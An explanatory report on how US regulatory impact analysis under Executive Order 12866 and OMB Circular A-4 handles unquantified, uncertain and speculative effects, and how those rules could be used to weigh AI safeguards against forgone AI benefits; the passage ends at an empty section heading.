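# Unquantified and Speculative Benefits in US Regulatory Impact Analysis, and Their Use as a Standard for AI Benefit Claims

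## Regulatory impact analysis and the circular that governs it

A regulatory impact analysis is a US federal agency's published assessment of a rule's benefits, costs and alternatives. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to prepare one for each of their most consequential rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explains how in its guidance, Circular A-4, which tells agencies to express effects in dollars where they can. Many effects are hard to express this way, such as the survival of a species or the prevention of a terrorist attack that might never have happened.

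AI safeguards, such as testing before release or delaying deployment, reduce the risk of harm from an AI system, but they may also hold back medicines or scientific results that the system would have helped produce. Weighing those benefits against a catastrophe is hard because nobody has measured either. Federal agencies have made comparisons of this sort under written rules for three decades, and those rules might also serve as a standard for claims about AI.

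### What Executive Order 12866 requires

Agencies must prepare the full analysis only for the largest rules, which officials call economically significant. Under the test in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a rule qualifies if it has "an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more" or materially harms such things as a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment or public health. The effect can be a benefit as well as a cost, so a rule that blocked $100 million a year in gains to consumers would qualify even if compliance cost companies almost nothing. President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023. President Trump revoked that order (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), and the threshold returned to $100 million.

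For an economically significant rule, the agency must assess the benefits and costs of its proposal and of reasonable alternatives, quantify them as far as feasible, and explain why it prefers its proposal. Other significant rules, such as those that raise novel legal or policy issues, need a shorter assessment. The duty also covers repeals, so an agency that withdraws a protection must count the lost benefits as a cost.

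The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, enforces these requirements. An agency sends OIRA the draft rule and its analysis before publication. OIRA then has up to 90 days, which can be extended, to review the draft and gather comments from other agencies, and it can return the rule with a written explanation. OIRA also reviews significant rules that do not meet the $100 million test. In July 2026, its list of rules under review included an Agriculture Department proposal on biotechnology products that was marked "No" for economic significance. As Robinson points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, OMB both writes the guidance and oversees its use.

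For most of the order's history, independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt from OIRA review. Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended that exemption, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) confirms that these agencies must now submit draft regulatory actions to OIRA before publishing them.

President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 barred regulatory action unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's order replaced it and changed the standard from "outweigh" to "justify". An agency may adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". This passage appears in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), along with the Clinton order's acknowledgment that some benefits and costs are difficult to quantify.

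Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year, brings $200 million in benefits that the agency can price, and also protects something it cannot price. A test in dollars alone would block the rule. Under Clinton's wording, the agency may adopt it if it gives reasons to think the unpriced protection is worth the missing $100 million, the sum a break-even analysis would calculate. The wording also helps opponents of a rule, because an agency may reject one whose priced benefits exceed its priced costs if the rule would sacrifice something important that nobody has priced. An agency can therefore include the claim that a safeguard blocks future cures as an unquantified cost, but it would have to justify the weight it gave the claim.

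Clinton's order also directs agencies to choose the alternative that maximizes net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. The order includes distributive impacts and equity in net benefits, not just money.

### The terms of the analysis

Every benefit and cost in the analysis is a difference from the *baseline*, the agency's best assessment of the world without the rule. Suppose a rule requires three months of outside testing before a developer may release an AI model. If the developer would have spent two of those months on its own tests anyway, the rule causes one month of delay, and the cost to users is what they would have gained from the model in that month. The model's whole value would count as a cost only if the rule stopped its release for good and nothing comparable took its place. Likewise, the rule's safety benefits include only the prevented harms that the developer's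 own tests would have missed.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative people give up when they use a resource in a particular way. In the 2003 version of the circular, OMB bases the value of both benefits and costs on opportunity cost, and recommends measuring it by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit. A forgone benefit, one that would have occurred without the measure under review, is therefore as much a cost as the wages of the engineers who run the tests.

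*Net benefits* are benefits minus costs. Advocates often quote a ratio of benefits to costs instead. OMB warned against this in 2023, partly because the ratio depends on whether the analyst counts a loss as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. For example, a safeguard might prevent $100 million of harm, cost $20 million to carry out and forgo $30 million of AI benefits. The ratio is 2 (100 to 50) if the analyst adds the forgone benefits to the costs, and 3.5 (70 to 20) if the analyst subtracts them from the benefits. Net benefits are $50 million either way.

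*Discounting* converts future effects into present values, on the view that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar later. For an effect that arrives in *t* years, the analyst divides its value by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate after inflation. Under the 2003 circular agencies calculate everything twice, at 7% and at 3%. The 7% rate comes from an older OMB document, Circular A-94 of 1992, and approximates the average return on private capital before tax. It suits rules that mainly displace investment. The 3% rate approximates the return that savers have earned on long-term government debt, and suits rules that mainly affect consumption. In the 2023 revision OMB replaced the pair with a default of 2%. The gap between these rates matters little over five years and a great deal over a century, as the present value of a $1 billion effect shows:

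| Constant yearly rate | Version of the circular | $1 billion in 30 years | $1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2003 | $131 million | $1.2 million |
| 3% | 2003 | $412 million | $52 million |
| 2% | 2023 | $552 million | $138 million |

A loss a hundred years away weighs about 120 times as much at a 2% discount rate as at 7%. OMB allowed lower rates for long-term effects in both versions of the circular. The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation at a lower, still positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, and the 2023 version had the default rate itself decline over very long periods. A low rate gives more relative weight to whichever effect comes later, which could be an AI catastrophe or the stream of benefits that a safeguard interrupts, so it does not by itself favor caution about AI.

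The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the dollar value that agencies give to small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. In the 2003 circular's example, a rule that cuts the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people saves two statistical lives a year, though nobody can know which two people these are. Economists estimate the VSL from what people accept or pay for slightly different risks, often by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. If each person would pay $10 for the one-in-a-million reduction, the VSL is $10 divided by one millionth, or $10 million, and the rule's benefit is $20 million a year. Most of the estimates that OMB reviewed in 2003 were between about $1 million and $10 million.

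The wage studies behind the VSL measure small risks spread over many people who expect their society to continue. They give little reason to trust the VSL multiplied by the population of a country, or of the world, as the value of preventing a disaster that would kill everyone in one event.

### From the 1996 guidance to the reinstatement of 2025

OMB first set out its advice on analysis under Clinton's order in a 1996 "best practices" document, which it reissued as formal guidance in 2000. Circular A-4 replaced both on September 17, 2003. In *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, Bolten (2003), then OMB's director, presented the circular as a refinement of the 1996 document. Graham, the head of OIRA, told agencies in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that the circular would take effect on January 1, 2004 for economically significant proposed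 rules and on January 1, 2005 for final ones.

The 2003 text then remained in effect for twenty years. OMB published a draft revision on April 6, 2023, under Biden's Executive Order 14094. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, describe its aim as reflecting new developments in economic and scientific understanding. After public comment and external peer review, OMB issued the final version on November 9, and the Federal Register notice rescinded the 2003 text (OMB 2023). The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), and it governed those final rules for about six weeks.

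On January 31, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs OMB's director in section 6(b) to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003. Memorandum M-25-15 made the change on February 12, 2025, according to OMB's list of memoranda. (Some accounts, including Robinson's, date the rescission to January.) OMB had also revised Circular A-94, the source of the 7% rate, in November 2023. On April 8, 2025, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked that revision and restored the 1992 text.

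The 2003 circular was still in force in December 2026 and governs agencies writing rules today. OMB's list, which runs to June 24, 2026, contains no later memorandum on Circular A-4, and OMB appears not to have published a draft of any successor. The 2023 version is still useful as a record of government economists' most recent views on how to do regulatory impact analysis.

The requirement to do the analysis at all still has critics. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) highlights an essay by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the cost-benefit analysis OIRA requires gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules and that the White House should exempt such rules.

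### How far the circular's authority reaches

Circular A-4 is White House advice that applies only to federal agencies. An AI company deciding whether to release a model has no duty to follow it, and neither does Congress or a state legislature writing an AI law. Where Congress has told an agency how to decide, for example by ordering it to protect health with an adequate margin of safety, the statute prevails. OMB accepted in 2023 that regulatory analysis "does not supplant" such requirements. Courts apply the statutes and general administrative law. Clinton's order gives private parties no right to sue over a breach, but judges do examine an agency's economic reasoning when they review a rule.

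Even inside the agencies, a favorable analysis does not guarantee that a rule will go ahead. Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one, and it caps the total cost of each agency's new rules. The cap counts only costs, so a safeguard whose benefits were many times its costs would still count against it, unless the law required the rule or OMB granted an exception. The order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security or homeland security function, so the ten-for-one requirement and the cap could apply to a consumer-protection rule on AI but not to a security rule with similar content.

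## What the guidance says about unquantified and speculative effects

To count delayed medical discoveries as a cost of an AI safeguard, an agency would first have to decide whether to express them in dollars, in some other number or in words. OMB's instructions for making this choice changed little between the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4, except on effects that may never happen.

### Dollars, then other numbers, then words

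Agencies state an effect in dollars if they can. If they cannot, they report it in another unit, such as deaths or acres of wetland, and they rely on words alone only when they have no number for it. OMB explained in 2023 that sound estimates are preferable to descriptions because they convey the size of an effect concisely.

Suppose a rule imposes a three-month delay on an AI system that reads medical scans. If good trials of the system exist, the agency can estimate how many deaths the delay would cause and multiply that number by the VSL. With weaker evidence, it might report only how many patients would have their scans read without the system. If the system is instead a research tool that might one day help chemists find new drugs, the agency may only be able to describe the effect of the delay.

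When an effect can be measured but not valued in dollars, the choice of unit matters. Both versions of the circular use the example of a water-quality rule that improves fishing. In 2003 OMB suggested reporting the miles of cleaner stream and the growth in game fish populations. In 2023 it suggested reporting visits to fishing areas and the number of fish caught, which are closer to what people gain from the rule. A count of scientific papers that researchers write with AI has the same weakness as miles of stream, because it could rise without any patient getting better.

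An effect that the agency can only describe does not count as zero. OMB warned in both versions that when important effects are not valued in dollars, the option with the largest net benefits in dollars is not necessarily the best one. Economists sometimes survey people about what they would pay to protect something they will never use, such as a remote wilderness. OMB noted in 2023 that a figure from a poor survey is not necessarily better than a description.

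Agencies can also give a rough estimate. In one of OMB's examples from 2023, three factories release by-products into the air, and the agency cannot model where the wind carries them. But it knows how many people live in the nearby towns, so it can make reasonable assumptions about distance and show the likely scale of exposure under several scenarios. OMB also advised agencies to revisit effects they had not quantified in the past, since better science might now make an estimate possible.

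### What an agency owes the reader when it has no number

An agency that leaves an effect unquantified still has to give the reasons, present any partial figures it has, and discuss the strengths and limits of its evidence. OMB asked for more when the effect could influence the decision, and the 2023 version was somewhat stricter than the 2003 one:

| Subject | 2003 circular | 2023 circular |
|---|---|---|
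| Missing number | Give the main reasons | Give the reasons and, ideally, outline the research that would supply the number |
| Nature, timing, likelihood, location and distribution | Details that an agency could use to explain a choice that depended on unquantified effects | Important to provide, where feasible, whenever the effects could inform a choice |
| Summary table | List all unquantified effects | List all effects without a number or a price, in a prominent place |
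| Most important effects | Highlight them, using professional judgment | Highlight them where feasible, with a reasoned explanation |

Agencies can group or rank effects to identify the most important ones. OMB suggested the same three factors in both versions of the guidance: how certain the effect is, how large it would be, and whether it could be reversed. It did not say how to weigh these factors against each other, so two agencies could follow the guidance and rank the same effects in opposite orders. For example, a few months' delay to a drug that is ready for sale is close to certain and limited in size, though the deaths in those months are permanent. An AI catastrophe is far less certain, but it could be enormous and impossible to undo.

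Saying only that a safeguard "will hold back cures" meets almost none of these duties. A proper description would name the diseases and the stage of research that the AI system speeds up. It would also estimate when patients would have received the treatment without the safeguard, and how likely that was. A claim that the safeguard prevents a catastrophe needs comparable detail about how the catastrophe would happen and how the safeguard would stop it.

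The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 analysis of a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes is an example of a documented gap. Kenkel, a Cornell economist and former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, discusses it in *Economic Efficiency-based Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a set of comments on the draft revision. The FDA estimated that less secondhand smoke would prevent 1,605 deaths a year, worth $18.9 billion at $11.8 million per statistical life. It gave no figure for what smokers would lose when they could no longer buy a product they like. Economists disagree about how far an addict's purchases reveal what is good for the addict. The FDA reviewed that research in a 12-page appendix, which ended with five technical problems that would have to be solved before the loss could be estimated.

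The FDA gave its reasons and set out what was missing, much as OMB would advise a year later. Kenkel still objects, because under the method in question the loss to smokers is zero only if their demand for cigarettes is entirely irrational. A reader who sees $18.9 billion on one side and a blank on the other may well take the blank for a zero. Readers could likewise overlook a safeguard's costs if the agency put a figure on the harm prevented but only described the research delayed, or its benefits if the agency put a figure on the delay but only described the catastrophe.

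### Hard to measure and uncertain

In 2023 OMB listed some reasons why an effect might resist measurement, and said the list was not exhaustive:

- What individuals would pay is the wrong measure of the effect's value to society. OMB's examples include human dignity, civil rights and justice.
- The usual assumptions about choice do not hold. Economists can find out what parents would pay for a young child's safety, but not what the child would pay.
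- The method is clear but the data do not exist. Scientists may not yet know how much harm a pollutant does, or the experiment that would tell them may be unethical.
- The data exist, but the analysis would take an unreasonable amount of time or money.

Forgone medical discoveries are hard to quantify mostly because data are missing. Economists can value an avoided death, but nobody can observe the research that would have happened without the safeguard. Data would also be missing for a catastrophe that killed most people, and the usual valuation methods would fail too, because OMB limits the value of a statistical life (VSL) to small changes in risk.

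OMB also separated effects that are hard to measure from effects that are uncertain. An effect is uncertain if analysts don't know whether it will happen or how large it will be, but know something about the probabilities or the possible outcomes. If a rule requires a chatbot company to check its users' identities, the loss of privacy is nearly certain but hard to price. Flood damage to houses next year is uncertain, but easy to price once it happens. A drug that an AI system might have discovered is both uncertain and hard to measure.

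Agencies address uncertainty with probabilities or, when they know too little to estimate those, with plausible scenarios and the evidence for each. They address effects that are hard to measure with the descriptions discussed above. An agency that calls a future cure "unquantifiable" has therefore not said whether the cure was likely, and OMB wanted it to address both likelihood and measurement as far as feasible.

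The 2003 circular has no such list, but it distinguishes between a risk whose size is known, but not how many people face it, and a risk whose very existence depends on highly speculative assumptions. Both would appear in the analysis without a number, and readers would learn only from the agency's explanation that the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Effects that may be too speculative to analyze

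Rules often have unintended side effects. Stricter fuel-economy standards can reduce pollution from refineries, but they may also make vehicles less safe. In its 2003 circular, OMB called these effects "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks", and advised agencies to start by listing them. It added that "highly speculative or minor consequences" may not be worth further formal analysis. This is the closest the circular comes to a rule for dismissing far-fetched claims, but OMB did not define "highly speculative".

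In the same passage, OMB told agencies to give priority to side effects that could change the ranking of the main options. Some highly speculative effects are large enough to do that. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times the yearly effect that makes a rule economically significant. The wording on speculation permits agencies to skip such an effect but doesn't require them to, and the instruction on priorities is a good reason to analyze it.

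OMB revised this passage in 2023. It removed "highly speculative" and wrote that minor side effects may not be worth formal analysis. It added that an effect is not necessarily minor just because it is uncertain or hard to measure, and that "low-probability but high-impact effects may be important to assess", quantitatively or otherwise. An agency could no longer cite the circular's wording to leave an AI catastrophe, or a remote chance of curing a major disease, out of its analysis just because it was speculative. The 2003 wording came back into force in February 2025.

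The 2003 permission applies to side effects, so a great deal depends on which effects an agency puts in that category. When a rule requires testing before release, preventing a catastrophe is the rule's purpose, and delayed medicines may look like a side effect that the agency can dismiss as speculative. If a later administration repeals the rule to speed up research, the medicines become the purpose and the catastrophe becomes the side effect. Each agency could use the same sentence to leave out the effect that was inconvenient for it. (An agency might instead treat the delay as a direct cost, since opportunity cost includes forgone benefits, and then the permission would not apply.)

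OMB limits this maneuver by requiring agencies, in both versions of the circular, to apply the same standards of information and analysis to side effects as to main effects. An agency that relied on a long chain of conjecture for its regulation's main benefit could not consistently reject a chain of similar quality because it led to a cost. The requirement does not specify how good the evidence must be, and an agency could meet it by rejecting both claims.

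In the 2023 version, OMB replaced "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" with the more neutral "additional benefits and costs", as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes. OMB also observed in a footnote that there may be at least as much evidence for an effect that seems secondary as for effects that seem more direct.

Both versions also use the word "speculative" when discussing *benefit transfer*, the practice of borrowing a value from an existing study because a new one would take too long. Agencies must judge whether a transfer is "too speculative to use in regulatory analysis". The event itself may be certain, but the borrowed value may not fit it. In 2023 OMB generally advised against applying a study of small changes to a much larger one, or a study of a unique place to an ordinary one. For example, a study of what people would pay for clearer views at the Grand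 Canyon should not set the value of cleaner air in a city. An analyst who multiplied the value of one successful drug by the thousands that AI might discover would need to explain why the thousandth was worth as much as the first.

### Lost innovation as a cost

OMB directly addressed lost innovation in both versions of the guidance. It observed that agencies tend to concentrate on benefits that are hard to quantify, but that costs can be hard to quantify too. Its example is a permit requirement that restricts factories from switching to new products or adopting new production methods. The 2003 version named the Environmental Protection Agency's New Source Review program, which requires permits for new plants and for major changes to old ones. OMB wrote that such programs may impose substantial costs on the economy that are very difficult to quantify.

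An agency can therefore list lost innovation as a cost without putting a number on it. The 2023 version added that the description should specify "who is affected and how". A description of a factory that has chosen a new process and is waiting for a permit easily meets that condition. A claim that a safeguard slows AI innovation in general does not, because it doesn't identify the developers or patients who would lose. It could meet the condition if, for example, a hospital group had already chosen a diagnostic tool that the safeguard would keep off the market for a year.

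OMB is more precise about product bans, whose cost it defines as the *net* benefit that people lose, after allowing for substitutes. Its examples in 2003 were bans on a drug, a food additive and a hazardous chemical. Because the measure is net benefit, a claim about lost medicines has to subtract what it would have cost to test and manufacture them. OMB made a related point in 2023 about rules that require companies to share safety information. The information protects people only if it leads to safer practices, so an agency that counts the injuries avoided must also count the cost of those practices.

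Kenkel thought the draft revision gave agencies too little help with costs of this kind, and asked OMB to discuss barriers to new companies and weaker incentives for research. Estimates exist for some of these effects. When the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, it estimated that each application to sell an e-liquid would cost the manufacturer between $182,000 and $2 million. It expected 50% to 87.5% of existing e-liquid manufacturers to stay out of the regulated market as a result. Economists could use such figures to estimate how much prices would rise and how much variety consumers would lose.

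Other innovations cannot be named in advance. Kenkel tells a story about Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board and argued in the 1970s for deregulating the airlines. When someone asked how the airlines would innovate, Kahn replied that if he knew, he could order them to do it. Later research credited deregulation with lower fares, more flights and higher productivity. An agency that ignored innovations nobody could specify would have missed those gains.

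The story is weaker support for large claims about AI. Kahn was predicting how an existing industry would respond to competition, and economists could check the prediction against fares within a few years. It is also a single success, so it doesn't show how often promises of unspecified innovation come true. Kenkel suggested that agencies consult industry experts about the research a rule might discourage. These experts would know the technology best, but many would have a financial interest in the answer. OMB added little on the subject. According to Robinson, who had separately asked for guidance on compliance costs, the final text discusses cost estimation only in general terms.

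### The dispute over the 2023 revision

OMB appointed nine peer reviewers for the draft. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, they met online on July 10, 2023, without seeking consensus, and wrote their reviews independently. Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues (2023) answered questions from OMB, and the consulting firm ICF compiled their answers as *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4*. Kenkel and Robinson were not on the panel but sent their views as members of the public. There were about 4,500 other submissions, of which only 185 were unique and substantive, by one count that Robinson cites.

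OMB asked peer reviewers how the guidance could encourage agencies to account for effects without a price. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) reports answering that this part of the draft was "very good as written". But Viscusi, a Vanderbilt economist known for his work on the value of a statistical life, called the extra weight the revision proposed for effects on poorer households arbitrary and urged OMB to abandon it. His approval of the section on unpriced effects suggests that economists could accept it without accepting the rest.

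Viscusi also suggested stronger wording on the baseline. In earlier research on polluted "Superfund" sites, he and James Hamilton had found that the Environmental Protection Agency often assumed future changes in land use without sound evidence, and that these assumptions affected the benefits it reported. He wanted agencies to use present conditions as the baseline unless they had credible grounds to expect something else. Speculation about AI could enter an analysis the same way. If an agency assumed that AI would double the rate of drug discovery, any delay to AI would appear to cause a great many deaths, and few readers would look for the conjecture in the baseline. OMB did not significantly change its section on baselines before the final version.

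In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), an economist at George Washington University, also approved of the draft's discussion of unpriced effects, calling it "fairly thorough". He wanted OMB to add some worked examples and a structured set of steps, beginning with a list of all possible benefits and costs. Robinson, a specialist in benefit-cost analysis at Harvard, wanted formulas in the text but thought that specific cases belonged in training courses, because busy analysts tend to copy an example without asking whether it fits. OMB's final version was closer to Cordes's advice, with several examples added to the chapter on benefits and costs.

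Kenkel made the most fundamental objection. He argued that benefit-cost analysis is meant to measure economic efficiency, and that agencies should describe any conflict between efficiency and values such as civil liberties but leave the judgment to elected officials and the public. In a hypothetical addition to the menthol case, he supposed that the ban led to 5,000 extra violations of civil liberties a year because police would stop people over illegal cigarettes. If the FDA went ahead to gain $18.9 billion in benefits, it would implicitly value the average violation at less than $3.78 million. Kenkel argued that the FDA has no evidence or expertise for putting a price on civil liberties.

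The arithmetic is sound and resembles a break-even calculation, but the same calculation can be made for any decision. If the FDA dropped the ban because of the violations, that would imply that each violation mattered more than $3.78 million. Someone has to choose, and Congress has often given that choice to the agency. Kenkel's advice works better for the analysis than for the decision, because readers can judge the agency's choice if the analysis shows the trade-off separately from the agency's opinion of it.

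Kenkel was also wrong to treat agency judgment as a departure from the earlier guidance. In one of the sentences he criticized, OMB told agencies to use professional judgment about unquantified factors and to assess how those factors might change the ranking of the options. Nearly the same sentence is in the 2003 circular, which he praised as firmly grounded in standard analysis. In 2003 OMB also told agencies to recommend which unquantified factors were important enough to consider in the decision.

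In its final text, OMB kept the sentence about professional judgment, but it later told agencies to present their evidence so that policymakers and the public could determine how important the unquantified effects were, which is close to what Kenkel wanted. OMB also moved further from his position by adding equity and justice to the values that individual willingness to pay cannot fully measure, and by asking agencies to display their table of unpriced effects prominently.

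Robinson doubted that better wording would accomplish much. She pointed out that, according to OMB's annual reports, the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. She could not tell whether the cause was missing data, lack of time, weak enforcement by OMB or a fear of undermining policies the administration favored. Most of her suggestions for training and research were outside the scope of the circular. A later White House report promoted research on the methods, but Robinson thought neither document did enough about training.

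## What the guidance requires when effects are uncertain

An agency that includes an uncertain effect has to show how likely the effect is and how much the case for the rule depends on it. Both versions of Circular A-4 have a separate section on how to do this. OMB asks for more analysis for larger rules, and a full probability analysis for the largest.

### Expected values and extreme cases

To find the *expected value* of an uncertain effect, an analyst multiplies each possible size by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a rule would delay an AI drug-discovery tool by three months, and the agency sees three possible outcomes (the figures are invented):

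| What the tool would have achieved in those months | Probability | Forgone benefit | Probability times benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that chemists would not have done anyway | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| Cheaper research | 25% | $200 million | $50 million |
| An important drug reaches patients sooner | 5% | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Expected value | | | $250 million |

If the rule also prevents $400 million of harm and has no other costs, its expected net benefit is $150 million. An opponent could truthfully say that the rule might cost $4 billion, and a supporter that it will probably cost nothing, but neither figure is a fair central estimate.

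In 2003 OMB wrote that worst-case analyses are usually inadequate, because they leave out the rest of the distribution and agencies cannot calculate expected net benefits from them. In 2023 it made a similar point, calling them "of limited use". Under both versions of the guidance, agencies should report a range and a central estimate, such as the mean or median. The mean and median can differ greatly when an effect is unlikely but very large. In the example, the median is zero because the tool would probably have achieved nothing, and only the mean reflects the chance of an important drug.

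Extreme assumptions also compound. To estimate the benefits of an air-pollution rule, analysts have to estimate its effect on emissions, then air quality, then health, and finally value the health improvement. If an analyst picks high values for three independent inputs, each with only a 10% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all three will be exceeded is one in a thousand. Viscusi urged OMB to insist on mean risks and to require a lower bound wherever an agency reports an upper one, which he says is not the norm at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA. An estimate of AI risk that used pessimistic assumptions at every step would have the same flaw, as would a forecast of AI cures that used optimistic ones.

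### Words, sensitivity analysis and formal probability analysis

The simplest method is to describe the main uncertainties in words. In the drug example, the agency would explain that most of the expected loss comes from one possible drug, and say what evidence it has that the tool would find such a drug.

*Sensitivity analysis* means recalculating the result under different assumptions. If the chance of the important drug is 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of achieving nothing falls to match, the expected loss rises to $450 million and the rule's net benefit falls to −$50 million. The sign changes when the chance reaches 8.75%, which OMB calls a "switch point". (Break-even analysis uses similar arithmetic when an agency has no probability to start from.) Under the 2003 circular, if a plausible change in assumptions reverses the result, the agency should investigate which assumption is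 better. Cordes thought agencies should do at least a simple sensitivity analysis, and noted that spreadsheet add-ons now make more sophisticated versions easy to run.

The most demanding method is *formal probability analysis*, which produces a probability distribution for the rule's benefits and costs. The agency usually assigns a distribution to each uncertain input. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value for each input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the rule would do more harm than good. OMB warned in 2003 that software often assumes the inputs are independent, which can distort the result. For example, an AI system capable enough to find drugs quickly might also be more dangerous, so an agency that drew the drug benefits and the harms independently would misjudge how often both are large.

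The 2003 circular requires formal probability analysis for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. For rules between $100 million and $1 billion, agencies should use more rigorous methods as the stakes rise, especially when net benefits are close to zero. They can use simpler methods if those are enough to show the conclusion holds up. Graham listed the $1 billion requirement among the circular's significant changes and warned agencies that OMB might return a rule whose analysis did not conform.

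OMB kept the $1 billion threshold in 2023 but asked for the formal analysis only "when feasible and appropriate". The 2003 text, with its stricter wording, has since been reinstated. An agency that claimed an AI safeguard would cost society more than $1 billion a year in lost discoveries would therefore have to try to estimate the probabilities behind that claim.

The threshold had critics from the start. Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* called it "seemingly arbitrary" and criticized OIRA for not explaining it. Any cutoff is arbitrary to some degree, but it makes sense to spend more on analysis when more is at stake. Graham and Noe (2026) cite a 1987 EPA study which found that society gained more than a thousand times as much from better environmental rules as the agency spent on benefit-cost analysis. But the EPA was judging its own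 work, and the figure is for benefit-cost analysis in general, so it doesn't show what formal probability analysis adds.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When data are missing, agencies can obtain probabilities through *expert elicitation*, a structured method of asking specialists for their judgments. OMB recommended it in 2003 to fill important gaps, and suggested that experts estimate distributions for particular inputs, which the agency could use in a simulation. Both versions mention the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. OMB added in 2023 that elicitation surveys often restrict contact between the experts. OMB did not say in either version how many experts to ask, how to choose them or what to do when they disagree.

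The EPA used expert elicitation to estimate how many early deaths fine particles in the air cause. When the experts disagreed, the agency reported each one's results separately, according to *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations* (Fraas and Lutter, 2010). Fraas and Lutter, economists who had both worked at OMB, accepted this as adequate for that one input, though they said they did so more for the agency's effort than for the quality of its work.

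The EPA's experts could draw on published studies of pollution and mortality, and the agency could compare the experts' answers with the studies' estimates. Nobody could check a probability of AI catastrophe this way. An agency would get more useful answers about AI by asking narrower questions, such as how often a particular test misses a dangerous capability, because later evidence could show whether the experts were right.

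### How often agencies do the formal analysis

Fraas and Lutter reviewed 13 large environmental rules that the EPA issued between 2005 and 2009. They checked whether the agency had quantified the uncertainty in three estimates: the effect of a given exposure on health, the amount of exposure, and the cost of the rule. Most of the agency's analyses did not do this for exposure or for costs. The EPA quantified the uncertainty in all three estimates for some rules and in none of them for an equal number. It did not have to do a formal analysis for one of the 13 rules, which fell below the $1 billion threshold.

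The EPA followed easier instructions much more often. It reported results at both the 3% and 7% discount rates for all but two of the rules. The two highest-scoring rules were both on drinking water, where a statute also requires the EPA to analyze costs and health benefits. Two rules are too few to prove much, but they suggest that agencies take a requirement more seriously when Congress writes it into law.

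The government's overall record is probably worse than these figures, because Fraas and Lutter left out rules for which the agency had not put both benefits and costs in dollars. Such rules are common. Graham and Noe cite a survey of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who found that only two had fully quantified benefits and costs. Nobody appears to have repeated Fraas and Lutter's count for more recent rules, so current practice could be better or worse.

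A range without probabilities may not show whether a rule is worthwhile. Fraas and Lutter list OMB's figures for the 2008 ozone standard, which are $1.6 billion to $14.9 billion a year in benefits and $6.7 billion to $7.7 billion a year in costs. The rule's net effect could therefore have been anything from a loss of about $6 billion a year to a gain of about $8 billion. A reader with only those ranges could not tell whether a loss or a gain was more likely.

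### Waiting for better information

Sometimes an agency can learn more by waiting. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. Releasing it is worth $1 billion if it is safe and causes a permanent loss of $5 billion if it is not, so immediate release has an expected value of $400 million. Now suppose a six-month test would show for certain whether the system is safe, but would reduce the benefit by $200 million. The agency would then allow release only if the system passed, and the expected value would be 90% of $800 million, or $720 million. Economists call the $320 million gain from being able to learn before deciding *option value*.

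Most of this value comes from the loss being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after only $500 million of damage, immediate release would be worth $850 million and the test would not be worth the delay. The test also has to be informative, because one that revealed nothing would reduce the expected value of release from $400 million to $220 million.

In 2003 OMB applied this reasoning mainly to the timing of the rule. If uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider doing more research before it regulates, particularly when the rule would require companies to make large or irreversible investments. The agency should count the lost option to wait as a cost of regulating immediately. If it goes ahead anyway, it should explain why the cost of getting more information, including any harm to the public during the delay, would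 exceed the value of that information.

In 2023, OMB shifted the emphasis, writing that delaying a rule's effects may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm. Its example was a natural resource that might have undiscovered uses. OMB also suggested that a rule could itself require data collection, so that an agency could act and learn at the same time.

The 2003 text is therefore more useful to opponents of an early AI safeguard, who can ask the agency to wait for evidence. But agencies following it should also carefully analyze the burdens of delay, including harm to health and safety, so an agency could still argue that waiting risks a permanent loss. The agency would have to show that the harm could happen before the evidence arrived.

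### Risk aversion and rare large losses

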